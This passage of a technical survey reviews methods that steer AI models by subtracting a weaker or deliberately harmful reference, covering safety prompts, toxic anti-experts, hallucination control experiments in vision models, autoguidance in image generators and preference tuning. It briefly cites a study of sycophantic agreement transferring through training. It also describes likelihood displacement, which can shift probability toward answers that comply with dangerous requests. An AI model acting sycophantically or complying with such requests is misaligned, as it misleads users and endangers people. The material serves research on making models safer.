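The same model can also supply both sides of the contrast if it receives two different prompts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call their version adversarial contrastive decoding in *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*. One prompt encourages the model to refuse harmful requests, and the other encourages it to comply with everything. The method multiplies the predictions under the harmful prompt by α and subtracts the result from the predictions under the safe prompt.

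Zhang, Zhao and colleagues made the final prompts by converting written instructions into the numbers that a model uses to represent words, then adjusting those numbers by training. The training data came from 100 safe and 100 unsafe requests, each with three sampled answers. The model's own weights stayed the same, and the training took only a few minutes on a graphics processor.

The experiments on adversarial contrastive decoding covered seven models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and five sets of 100 harmful requests. On average, 71% of answers were harmless with an ordinary written safety prompt and 92% with adversarial contrastive decoding. The least safe models improved most, and a version of Llama 2 trained without safety examples went from 50% to 92%. Two chat models with extensive safety training had almost no room to improve because 98% to 100% of their answers were already harmless.

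A hand-written harmful prompt was no better as a negative reference than no system prompt. Subtracting the model's predictions under the harmful prompt from its predictions under the written safety prompt gave 84% harmless answers. Subtracting its predictions without any system prompt instead gave 85%. The difference between having and not having a safety prompt was apparently enough to steer the model.

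The harmful prompt was almost useless unless paired with a safe one. The table below shows results for the version of Llama 2 without safety examples on three of the request sets.

| Prompt on the positive side | Prompt on the subtracted side | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Trained harmful prompt | 15–19% |
| Written safety prompt | Trained harmful prompt | 82–87% |
| Trained safety prompt | None | 68–92% |
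| Trained safety prompt | Trained harmful prompt | 93–96% |

Without a safety prompt, this model already tends to comply with harmful requests, so both sides of the subtraction favour similar answers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to this weak contrast. The sentiment result in DExperts is similar, because there too the target strongly favoured the unwanted output. A developer who relies on a bad reference alone therefore needs a target that already behaves well some of the time.

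The effect on helpfulness varied by model. ChatGPT compared each model's answers to 100 ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. Steering lowered one model's win rate from 92% to 85% and changed the other two models' rates by no more than one percentage point. Truthfulness changed little. Raising α improved safety at first and then reduced it, because strong subtraction also suppressed good tokens. The researchers recommend an α of about 0.4 or 0.5.

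### Using a toxic model to clean training data

In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a toxic model only to rewrite training data, rather than running it throughout generation. They fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on hate speech. They then instructed a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to rewrite the hateful texts without the toxicity, while the toxic model steered its choice of words.

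At each step, the method measures how far the two models' predictions differ. A larger difference makes the penalty stronger and applies it to more candidate tokens, but only to those that the toxic model gives a higher probability than the rewriting model does. The system produces several versions of each text and keeps the one that best combines low toxicity with a meaning close to the original. Other models can then be trained on the rewritten texts without running the toxic model.

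Shao and colleagues fine-tuned four older models on this data and tested them on prompts containing open or implied hostility towards social groups. For GPT-2 XL, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among 25 fell from 54% to 18%. For prompts about disability, which the training data didn't cover, it fell from 40% to 19%. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the share on subjects the training data did cover fell from 59% to 16%.

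The text became less natural and much less varied. Perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.5 for GPT-2 XL and from 7.5 to 18.4 for Llama 2, and the variety of three-word sequences in their output fell by about half. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 1 point for GPT-2 XL and 2.3 points for Llama 2.

The toxic model accounted for much of the improvement. When GPT-2 XL trained on text rewritten from the instruction alone, 48% of prompts still led to toxic output. When the toxic model also steered the rewriting, 26% did. Shao and colleagues used the same toxicity classifier to select rewritten texts and to test the finished models, which could exaggerate the full method's results. But the 48% and 26% figures come from tests with only one rewritten version of each text and no selection, so the shared classifier does not explain the difference between them.

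### When the target, the reference or the test changes

These studies usually report a score for one reference, one target and one set of questions. None of them tests the same reference with successive versions of a target, so they cannot show whether this year's reference would still help next year's model. A few of the comparisons come close to testing this.

Shao and colleagues used the same small toxic model to steer rewriting models of different sizes. Steering clearly helped the model with 3 billion parameters. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it was almost ineffective and slightly reduced the quality of the text, probably because that model followed the instruction well enough without help. Steering also made the text worse with the 0.5-billion-parameter model. A toxic reference that helps one model can therefore be useless for a better one.

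In DExperts, reference models based on GPT-2 worked just as well on GPT-3, but that version of GPT-3 was almost exactly as toxic as GPT-2 before steering, so there was just as much toxicity to remove. The result is therefore weaker evidence for the opposite conclusion than it seems.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether a reference made for one task works on another. On HellaSwag, copies damaged for other tasks gave accuracies of 80.4% to 83.4%, a little below the 84.2% from the copy made for HellaSwag but well above the unsteered model's 77.6%. On a test of choosing factual continuations of news articles, the copy made for that test raised accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%, but four of the seven copies made for other tasks lowered it. They found that references tend to transfer better between tasks that rely on similar attention heads.

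*Goodtriever* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) replaces the two trained models in DExperts with two searchable collections of text, one toxic and one non-toxic. For each new token, it finds the stored passages most similar to the text so far and calculates probabilities from the words that followed them. It then combines these probabilities with the target model's in the same way as DExperts. Updating the reference only requires adding or removing text.

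To imitate toxicity that changes over time, the researchers added five batches of toxic comments one after another, each about a different demographic group. The batches did not follow the comments' dates, so the experiment tests new subjects more directly than changes in language. For comparison, the researchers updated a DExperts anti-expert either by retraining it from scratch on every batch so far or by training it further on only the newest batch. The non-toxic expert stayed the same.

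Continued training on the newest batch gave the worst results, and steering did not improve as more batches arrived. The researchers attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what a model learned earlier. An anti-expert can therefore remain toxic while losing its usefulness against older kinds of toxicity, and a developer who tests it only on the latest material would miss this. The searchable collections worked about as well as training from scratch on all the data.

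The tool that scores the output can change too. Goodtriever's evaluation used the same 10,000 prompts as DExperts and the same unsteered GPT-2 Large, but it found toxic output for 25% of the prompts, while the DExperts paper had reported 52%. DExperts reduced the new figure to between 2% and 3%, depending on its training data, so the main conclusion still held. But a reader who compared a new method's score with the DExperts paper's 2021 score could mistake a change in the scoring tool for an improvement in the model.

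Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, traced the problem to Perspective API, whose operators retrain it without always telling users. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the large public collection of prompts from which DExperts had taken its 10,000. The API classified 11,676 prompts as toxic, down from 21,744 in scores collected by September 2020.

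The changes affected some methods more than others. When the team rescored text that earlier studies had released, one detoxification method looked worse relative to its competitors than it had at publication, and another looked better. The team also rescored the outputs of 37 models on HELM, a public benchmark then about six months old. The toxicity score changed for only 13 models, but this caused 24 changes in the ranking.

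Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the generated text along with the date on which they scored it, so that others can score old and new outputs with the same version of the scoring service. Anyone tracking a negative reference over several years would need to do the same. Otherwise, a change in the service could look like drift in the reference, or hide real drift.

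## Control experiments on which bad models carry a useful signal

Subtracting a bad model's predictions pushes the target model away from whatever the bad model favours, but it can also sharpen the target's distribution, and the plausibility constraint removes unlikely tokens whatever the bad model predicts. A better score after steering therefore doesn't prove that the bad model's faults contributed to the improvement. Researchers can test this by replacing the bad model with something that carries no information, such as random noise or a fixed number, and checking whether the improvement remains.

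The most thorough control experiments are on models that answer questions about images, where most of the improvement remains without the bad model. By contrast, experiments on image generators used a different kind of weak reference and produced large improvements that depended on the choice of reference.

### Subtracting a model that sees a damaged image

Models that describe images sometimes mention objects that aren't there. A common explanation is that they rely too much on which objects usually appear together, so a table with plates makes them more likely to mention a fork. Several methods try to isolate this bias by running the same model again on damaged input and subtracting the result. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) gives the reasoning behind one such method: noise in the input disrupts correct perception but leaves statistical biases intact,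 so subtraction should remove the biases and keep the perception.

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these methods. In visual contrastive decoding, the second run sees a noisy version of the image. In instruction contrastive decoding, it sees the original image but receives a misleading instruction along with the question. Self-introspective decoding keeps only the parts of the image that get the least attention in the model's early layers.

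LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, answered 9,000 questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". Half of the questions named an object that was absent, and the model wrongly answered "yes" to 5.7% of those. A useful reference would push these false answers, about 257 in total, towards "no" and leave the 3,453 correct "yes" answers unchanged.

For each question, the researchers measured how far the subtraction shifted the logit of "yes" relative to that of "no". They calculated the probability that a randomly chosen false "yes" is shifted further towards "no" than a randomly chosen true one. This probability, called the AUC, is 0.5 if the shift is unrelated to whether the answer is false, and 1 if it separates the two groups perfectly. In the table, a positive shift favours "yes".

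| Input to the reference | AUC | Average shift, false "yes" | Average shift, true "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image with added noise | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 |
| Misleading instruction | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| Least-attended parts of the image | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 |

The noisy-image reference was no better than chance at separating false answers from true ones, and subtracting it pushed 96.5% of the false answers further towards "yes". The misleading instruction moved false answers in the right direction, but only by 0.17, which rarely changes the answer because "yes" led "no" by about 3.2 in a typical "yes" answer. The third method has the highest AUC because it pushes true answers towards "yes" harder than false ones, but correcting a false "yes" requires a push towards "no".

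An AUC near 0.5 could also mean that the test is too crude. To check, Bendre and colleagues built an artificial shift from an estimate of whether each object was really in the image. This shift had an AUC of about 0.89 on the same test, so the test can detect a shift that targets false answers.

The paper attributes the result to cancellation, meaning that subtracting one run from the other removes whatever information both contain. The reference still contains information about the object, because a simple classifier can detect from its internal activations whether the object is present. This explanation fits the misleading instruction well, since the classifier's AUC there was 0.94, about the same as for the undamaged run. With the damaged images, the AUC was only 0.78 and 0.80. Those references had lost part of the information, so the subtraction should have preserved some of it, and cancellation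 can't be the whole explanation for them.

### A push towards "yes"

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) had already found another part of the explanation. A model given a noisy image mostly answers "no" rather than reporting more objects that aren't there. On one set of questions, half of which had "yes" as the correct answer, noise reduced the share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 28.2%. Subtracting a reference that is biased towards "no" pushes the target towards "yes", whatever is in the picture.

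Whether steering helps depends on the target's existing bias toward "yes" or "no". On one set, the target answered "yes" too rarely, and steering raised its accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On a harder set from another collection of images, the target already answered "yes" 54.0% of the time, and steering lowered its accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

Yin and colleagues then tried two sham methods unrelated to seeing objects. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the question, and the other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. With a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, the first raised accuracy from 86.7% to 90.2% and the second raised it to 90.0%, compared with 89.2% for subtracting the noisy-image reference.

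Bendre and colleagues used an even simpler sham, which adds the same number to the "yes" logit for every question. The best number gave an accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for the unsteered model and 85.9% for the best of the three real methods. They chose the number using the same questions that they scored, which slightly inflates its accuracy. But they also replaced each method's shifts with that method's average, which doesn't require choosing a number. Accuracy then rose from 85.0% to 86.5% for the noisy image and from 85.9% to 86.4% for the least-attended parts, and it fell by only 0.1 points for the misleading instruction. Any information about the image would have to be in the variation from question to question, and that variation was useless or harmful.

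### Random noise in place of the reference

A change in the balance between "yes" and "no" can't explain results on free text. Bendre and colleagues therefore asked models to describe 500 photographs in detail and counted the captions that mentioned at least one absent object. They also replaced the real difference between target and reference with random numbers of the same average and spread, and left the plausibility constraint in place. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5:

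| How the model chose each token | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4% |
| Sampling with the plausibility constraint, no reference | 53.4% |
| Subtracting the noisy-image reference | 57.2% |
| Random numbers matched to that method | 51.4% |
| Subtracting the least-attended-parts reference | 51.8% |
| Random numbers matched to that method | 51.5% |
| Always taking the most likely token | 50.0% |

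With 500 captions, chance typically moves such a percentage by about two points, so most of the small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference. The noisy-image reference produced a larger gap. Sampling with the constraint alone did about four points better than sampling with both the constraint and this reference, which suggests that subtracting the reference made the captions worse.

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, produced the fewest captions that mentioned absent objects on all three models tested. On Qwen2.5-VL, 22.8% of captions mentioned absent objects with greedy decoding, compared with 28.8% and 29.6% with the two contrastive methods.

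An example from Yin and colleagues shows why the constraint helps by itself. Asked whether an image contains a cell phone, the model gives the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so ordinary sampling is wrong 8.8% of the time. With β = 0.1, the constraint removes every token with a probability below 9.12%, including "yes", so the model always answers correctly. Researchers who compare a contrastive method with ordinary sampling credit this improvement to the reference.

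### Some damaged inputs do carry information

Bendre and colleagues also report that the subtraction raised the logits of absent objects more often than it lowered them, for every method and model. That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers only words that ended up in the captions, and a word is more likely to end up there if its logit went up. Raising a token's logit also doesn't make the token more probable if the logits of its competitors rise further.

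The same paper also reports results for the ten most likely tokens at each step, whether or not the model chose them. Among these tokens, subtracting the least-attended-parts reference raised the logits of objects in the picture more than those of absent objects on all three models. The average changes were 0.51 for present objects and −0.19 for absent ones on LLaVA-1.5, 0.57 and 0.23 on Qwen2.5-VL, and 1.08 and 0.43 on InternVL3. The other two methods showed no clear difference between present and absent objects. At least one of the three references therefore seems to contain a little information about which objects are in the picture.

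Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, built a benchmark on this kind of relative comparison. Each of its 2,000 main questions shows a photograph and lists five objects, only one of which is present. Some of the absent ones are there because they often appear in similar scenes. The researchers compare the logits before applying the plausibility constraint, and count how often subtraction gives the real object a larger boost than the absent ones get on average. They added a fourth method, attentional vision calibration, whose reference keeps only the parts of the image that attract unusually strong attention. The results for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters were:

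| Input to the reference | Subtraction favours the real object | Accuracy at α = 1 | Accuracy at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Image with added noise | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| Misleading instruction | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| Least-attended parts | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| Most-attended parts | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

The three research groups agree that the noisy-image reference doesn't help distinguish real objects from absent ones, and that the plausibility constraint and a shift towards "yes" can both inflate scores. Chen and colleagues disagree with the others about the remaining references, which usually favoured the right object on this model.

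Their results for α = 3 show why the direction in which a reference shifts the answers matters more than the size of the shift. At α = 1, subtracting the least-attended-parts reference corrected 288 answers but made 81 correct answers wrong, while the misleading instruction corrected 135 and made 8 wrong. Tripling the contrast strength α amplified both the good and the bad shifts, so accuracy rose with the misleading instruction and fell with the least-attended parts.

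These accuracy gains call for some caution because the baseline samples its answers from the model's probabilities. A reference that is merely less confident than the target would sharpen the target's distribution and improve on such a baseline, even with no information about the picture. Gains on multiple-choice questions also didn't always carry over to free text. In a separate test of image descriptions, 46.4% contained invented content without steering. The share rose to 48.0% with the most-attended-parts reference, which had done best on the multiple-choice questions, but was 39.0% with the least-attended-parts reference.

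The method can also have the opposite effect on a different target model. Subtracting the misleading-instruction reference favoured the real object on 93.6% of questions with the smaller LLaVA model, but on only 5.6% with a 13-billion-parameter InstructBLIP model, whose accuracy fell from 21.8% to 12.8%. This may be partly because Chen and colleagues inserted the instruction at a different point in that model. Even so, a developer who switches targets can't assume that a reference made the same way will still favour the correct answer.

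### Matched and mismatched damage in image generators

The clearest evidence on what makes a reference useful comes from diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over many small steps. At each step, a network predicts what the clean image looks like. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, run a weaker version of the network alongside the main one. Their method, autoguidance, adds α times the difference between the two predictions to the main network's prediction, as contrastive decoding does with logits.

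Karras and colleagues' explanation is that training heavily penalises a model for assigning almost no probability to any real image, so a model with limited capacity spreads its probability too widely and sometimes produces broken images. A weaker version of the same model spreads its probability even further, and they expect it to make "broadly similar errors in the same regions, only stronger". The difference between the two predictions then points back towards realistic images.

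To test this, they damaged a good image generator, mildly to make the target and more severely to make the reference. The damage was either dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units, or extra noise in the input. They measured quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. The undamaged generator had an FID of 2.56.

| Damage to the target | Damage to the reference | FID without steering | Best FID with steering |
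|---|---|---|---|
| 5% dropout | 10% dropout | 4.98 | 2.55 |
| 10% more noise | 20% more noise | 3.96 | 2.56 |
| Dropout | More noise | 4.98 | No improvement |
| More noise | Dropout | 3.96 | No improvement |

Steering removed essentially all of the damage when the target and reference networks were damaged in the same way, and none of it when they were damaged in different ways. The references were the more severely damaged networks, with FIDs of 15.00 and 9.73. All of them were much worse than their targets, so being worse was not enough to make a reference useful.

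The result also fits the earlier calculation of how errors cancel, in which a reference with twice the target's damage should cancel the error at a contrast strength of α = 1. The best strength was 1.0 for noise and 1.25 for dropout.

### Which weaker versions work

An ordinary image generator's errors come from too little capacity and too little training, not from artificial dropout, so Karras and colleagues chose a reference that was one size smaller than the target and had one sixteenth of its training. Steering away from it improved the FID from 2.56 to 1.34 on images of 512 by 512 pixels. A reference that was only undertrained gave 1.51, and one that was only smaller gave 2.13. Steering also improved the FID from 11.67 to 3.86 for a version of the generator that takes no input specifying what to draw and had produced mostly unusable images.

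The amount of training didn't have to be exactly right. Halving the reference's training again was almost as good, while doubling it made the results slightly worse. Halving it gives the same ratio of training as keeping the reference fixed and training the target for twice as long, so an old reference may stay useful as its target trains further. But Karras and colleagues changed only the reference, so they didn't test that case directly.

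Several references that were easier to produce failed. Artificially damaging the finished target didn't work at all, and neither did storing a target's weights at even lower numerical precision. Training the reference on less data brought no benefit.

Gu and Hou (2025), in *In-situ Autoguidance*, tried to avoid training a second network by switching on dropout in the target itself. They argue that this is the most compatible damage possible, because both predictions come from the same weights. On the same generator, the FID was 2.57 with steering and 2.56 without, and a second measure of distance from real images worsened from 68.64 to 90.05. Steering therefore gave no benefit on either measure, although they present the result as a promising start. The condition of matching errors would predict this, because sharing weights with the target doesn't give the reference the target's own faults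 in a stronger form.

The stage of training the reference comes from can matter a great deal. In *How to Guide Your Language Flow*, Dilip, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied autoguidance to diffusion models that generate text. They found that the variety of words in such a model's output rises quickly partway through training, and that a saved copy of the model worked as a reference only if it was saved before that rise.

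A small network that reads the target's early layers and tries to predict the final output from them gave better results. For the largest model of one type, it improved perplexity, measured with GPT-2 Large, from 38 to 23 at the same variety of words. Attaching the network to late layers made its predictions almost the same as the target's and removed the useful difference, so a reference can be too good as well as too different.

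Karras and colleagues warn about a related problem with early snapshots of large image generators. Developers often train these models in stages and change the data between stages. An early snapshot then differs from the final model in what it learned about as well as in how well it learned it, and steering would amplify both differences. A small gap in quality is also a risk, because two networks also differ by chance, for example in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. *MolGuidance* (2025), which applies autoguidance to generating molecules, repeats the advice that the gap in quality must be large enough to outweigh these chance differences.

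*Weak-to-Strong Diffusion with Reflection* (2025) argues that the reference doesn't have to be a degraded copy, and that two models can form a useful pair if they differ in how they interpret prompts or sample images. One of its pairs uses the standard model as the reference for a model tuned to human preferences. If the tuned model only partly matches what people prefer, this pair still fits the condition that the reference has the same shortcoming as the better model to a greater degree.

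### Several references, or one reference with two instructions

If one weak model shares only some of the target's faults, several weak models together might cover more. *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation* (Sen, Dasgupta and Waghela, 2025) averaged the log-probabilities of up to three weak models and subtracted the average from the log-probabilities of a larger GPT-2 or OPT model. On news text, a score for staying on topic rose from 0.52 with ordinary contrastive decoding to 0.57, and a score for varied wording rose from 0.65 to 0.69. Human raters preferred the new method for coherence in 57.6% of comparisons and saw no real difference in fluency.

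Another version of the method penalises a token only to the extent that several amateurs agree on it. Removing this consensus rule reduced the topic score to 0.49, below the 0.51 for a single amateur, so adding amateurs doesn't automatically help. The algebra of errors suggests that this is because averaging reduces mistakes specific to one amateur, but steering still multiplies the target's own mistakes by 1 + α unless the amateurs share them.

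In a further test on encyclopedic text, Sen and colleagues replaced one of the three amateurs with a model fine-tuned on informal writing, and the output's formality score rose from 0.74 to 0.81. When they used a model fine-tuned on toxic comments instead, it rose to 0.83. The larger increase with the toxic model suggests that much of the effect comes from the style that online comments share. Sen and colleagues don't report whether the toxic model reduced toxicity, or what happens with a model fine-tuned on neutral text.

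Giving one small model two opposite instructions avoids much of this problem, because the model's general weaknesses appear under both instructions and cancel. *DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026) uses this to shorten the reasoning that a larger model writes before its answer. A model with 0.6 billion parameters reads the larger model's reasoning so far, once with an instruction to be brief and once with an instruction to double-check everything. The method adds the difference between the two outputs to the logits of the larger model, Qwen3-32B, which is about fifty times the size. Across seven benchmarks, Qwen3-32B's reasoning became 31% shorter and its accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.9%.

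Two comparisons suggest that the method depends on the small model's specific predictions. Luo and Chen ran a control that applied the push to random tokens, and conclude that the shortening depends on which tokens the small model pushes down. They also compared the method with a fixed ban on 17 words, such as "wait" and "however", that often start another round of checking. The ban shortened the reasoning by only 20% and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points overall and by more than 14 points on one mathematics competition. The ban was a poor substitute for the small model, whereas a constant push could replace the reference on yes-or-no questions about images.

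### What this means for deliberately bad models

All of these results fit the condition derived from the algebra of errors, which is that **the reference must make the same errors as the target, but more strongly**. A noisy image fails because it gives the reference a different fault. The target names objects that aren't there, while the reference mostly overlooks objects that are. Subtracting the reference from the target is like steering a generator degraded by dropout away from one degraded by noise.

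The failure of damaged inputs therefore doesn't establish whether fine-tuned anti-experts carry a useful signal. Developers train an anti-expert on examples of the fault they want to remove, so its difference from the target model should contain that fault. The sentiment experiments by Liu and colleagues support this. Subtracting the positive model made some continuations negative even on prompts that had almost always led to positive text. Sharpening alone would have made positive continuations even more common on those prompts.

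The anti-expert studies compare a steered model with the unsteered one, or one bad reference with another. They don't compare a bad reference with random noise of the same size under the same plausibility constraint, which is the control that undermined the damaged-input methods. This control matters especially for toxicity, because the main measure in DExperts depends only on the most toxic of 25 continuations. Anything that makes the continuations more alike can therefore improve the score without making a typical continuation less toxic.

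Sharpening could have this effect when a method subtracts only an anti-expert. It explains the effect less well when a method combines an expert and an anti-expert, because sharpening isn't built into that formula.

A second missing control would separate the effect of the anti-expert's toxicity from the effects of everything else that fine-tuning changes. Researchers could fine-tune another copy of the same model on an equal number of harmless comments from the same websites, then subtract that copy at the same contrast strength. If this reduced toxicity just as much, the anti-expert's toxicity would not be the cause of the reduction. In the work on false answers by Zhang, Cui and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues, references that nobody had trained to get facts wrong already gave much of the improvement, which suggests that this control matters.

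Both controls take little compute compared with training the target, so a developer could repeat them after every update to the target. Experiments on weights can use a similar control, subtracting a random vector of the same length. If an anti-expert once did much better than noise but no longer does, it has stopped being useful, even if it is as toxic as before.

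## Training on pairs in which the rejected answer comes from a weaker model

A developer can collect a bad model's answers once and train the target model to avoid them, instead of running the bad model beside the target for every token. In preference tuning, these answers become the rejected ones. Training needs their text but not the bad model's token probabilities, so the two models can have different vocabularies.

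After training, the target model takes no more compute to run than before. The rejected answers normally stay the same once collected, although some methods collect new ones from earlier copies of the target as it improves.

### How a file of pairs encodes a subtraction

For a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, DPO minimises

−log σ( κ · [ log(P(y⁺)/P₀(y⁺)) − log(P(y⁻)/P₀(y⁻)) ] )

P is the target during training, P₀ is a frozen copy from before training, and κ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from that copy. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

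Suppose one model wrote every chosen answer and another wrote every rejected answer. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, note that the reward that best explains such labels is the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, log(P⁺/P⁻). The best model for a given reward multiplies each starting probability by e^(reward/κ), so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training would end at a distribution proportional to

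P₀ · (P⁺ / P⁻)^(1/κ)

This is the DExperts formula with α = 1/κ, applied to whole answers instead of single tokens. If the target generated the chosen answers, P⁺ equals P₀ and the formula becomes the one for subtracting only an amateur. Preference tuning on such pairs therefore builds the subtraction into the target's weights, along with any unintended differences between the two models.

### Preferring weak answers over weaker ones

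Geng and colleagues propose the delta learning hypothesis, that the difference in quality between two answers can improve a model trained on them even if neither answer is better than the model's own. In their most direct test, Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family each answered the same 50,000 prompts. The researchers then trained the 8B model on these answers in several ways.

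| Training of the 8B model | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, own answers preferred over the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers preferred over its own | 63.2 |

The gain of 0.4 points is small, although seven of the eight scores rose. The reversed pairs make it more convincing because they use the same prompts, texts and training method. The 1.1-point gap between the last two rows must therefore come from the direction of the preference or from chance.

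Gains were larger for a target that had not yet gone through preference tuning. An intermediate version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. Training it to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 3B, which averages 57.5, over answers from the 1.5B version raised its average to 63.4. Tülu 3's official preference data, which relied on much larger models to write answers and on GPT-4o to score them, gave 63.0. The average still rose from 57.2 to 59.3 when the chosen answers came from the 1.5B model, which scores 11.4 points below the target, and the rejected answers came from a 0.5B model.

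The approach also works on longer reasoning. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) used a 7B model's reasoning as the chosen answers and a 3B model's as the rejected ones. After training, the model performed better than before and nearly as well as one trained on pairs from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger reasoning model.

To find out how bad the rejected answers should be, Geng and colleagues tested all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. The trained model's performance rose with the gap in ratings between chosen and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55 points, and then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers also stopped helping much once they were about as good as the trained model's own.

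### A direction without a stopping point

A toy experiment by Geng and colleagues shows how far this kind of training can overshoot. They counted the bold section headings in answers from Llama 3.2 3B and treated more headings as better. Before training, the model averaged 5.9 headings per answer.

| Training | Bold sections per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with nine sections | 24.6 |
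| Fine-tuning on answers with three sections | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with two sections | 2.9 |
| DPO, three sections preferred over two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two sections preferred over three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three sections preferred over three | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three sections made it use fewer headings than before. Training it to prefer answers with three sections over answers with two made it use 81 headings, and nearly every word became a heading. Pairs with equal numbers of sections had almost no effect, so the difference between the answers caused the increase.

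**The pairs show the target which way to change but not when to stop.** DPO gives a pair less weight once the target clearly ranks its two answers correctly, but that weight depends on the stored answers, not on how many headings the target now writes. No pair contains an answer with 80 headings, so nothing in the data shows that 80 is too many. The formula doesn't set a limit either, because P⁺/P⁻ is undefined for an answer that neither model would write.

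### When both answers become less likely

Two of the 21 Qwen pairings made the target worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen answers, and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected answers both became less likely during training.

The DPO loss can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely, because it depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. Suppose the target gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.30, the rejected one 0.20 and all other answers a total of 0.50. If training lowers the first two to 0.10 and 0.001, the chosen answer goes from 1.5 times as likely as the rejected one to 100 times as likely, and the loss falls. But the other answers now have a total probability of 0.899, and the pair contains no information about which of them are good.

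Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It can be dangerous if the two answers resemble each other and their opposite is harmful. For example, if both answers refuse a dangerous request and the developer prefers the more polite one, the lost probability could go to an answer that complies.

Subtraction during generation is more predictable than training on pairs, because a fixed formula determines how the lost probability is redistributed. In training, the probabilities of all answers depend on the same weights, so a step that makes one answer less likely can also make similar answers less likely, and make others that nobody examined more likely.

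Geng and colleagues suspect that displacement is most harmful when both answers are much better than the target model's own, because the target then learns to avoid good behaviour. If so, a rejected answer can be too good to serve as a negative reference. They leave open which properties of a pair, apart from the size of the quality gap, make it useful.

### What the theorem assumes

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into two classes. Each input is a list of d independent, normally distributed numbers, and its correct label depends on which side of a plane through the origin it falls. A model is a direction in d-dimensional space. Its error rate is the angle between its direction and the correct one, divided by 180 degrees, so a model with 80% accuracy is off by 36 degrees.

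Two teachers label every input, and the target model trains to prefer the better teacher's label over the weaker one's. The loss is simpler than DPO's because it omits the frozen reference model and the sigmoid. On average, each update moves the target along the better teacher's direction minus the weaker teacher's, wherever the target currently is.

Let c₀, c⁺ and c⁻ be the cosines of the angles that the target, the chosen teacher and the rejected teacher make with the correct direction. Let e₀, e⁺ and e⁻ be the parts of their directions, each scaled to length one, that are perpendicular to the correct one. These are their errors. Training starts to improve the target when

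(c⁺ − c⁻)(1 − c₀²) > c₀ · ⟨e₀, e⁺ − e⁻⟩

The left side is the useful signal from the gap between the teachers. The angle brackets on the right measure how much the target's errors align with the difference between the teachers' errors. The right side is large when the chosen teacher shares the target's mistakes more than the rejected teacher does. The condition does not require either teacher to be as good as the target.

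The theorem also assumes enough dimensions, small steps, large batches and a suitable training length. If training runs too long, the target learns the teachers' errors.

In a high-dimensional space, randomly drawn errors are almost perpendicular to one another, so the right side is usually close to zero. When the target is 80% accurate, the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, and there are more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs improve the target.

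Random errors are a generous assumption for language models, because they learn from overlapping text. The assumption also fails when the target writes the chosen answers itself, as in the experiment with the 8B model and its 3B sibling. Setting e⁺ equal to e₀ gives a stricter condition. For a target with 80% accuracy and a reference with 60%, the cosine between their errors must be above about 0.24. A reference with unrelated errors would make the target worse. The reference has to share the target's mistakes and make them more strongly, as autoguidance also required in image generators.

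By the same condition, a fixed set of pairs can become a less reliable guide as the target improves. If the target's accuracy rises from 80% to 90% while the teachers stay the same, the factor 1 − c₀² falls from 0.35 to 0.10, and the number of dimensions that guarantees success for 90% of teacher pairs rises from about 1,600 to about 29,000.

### Olmo 3

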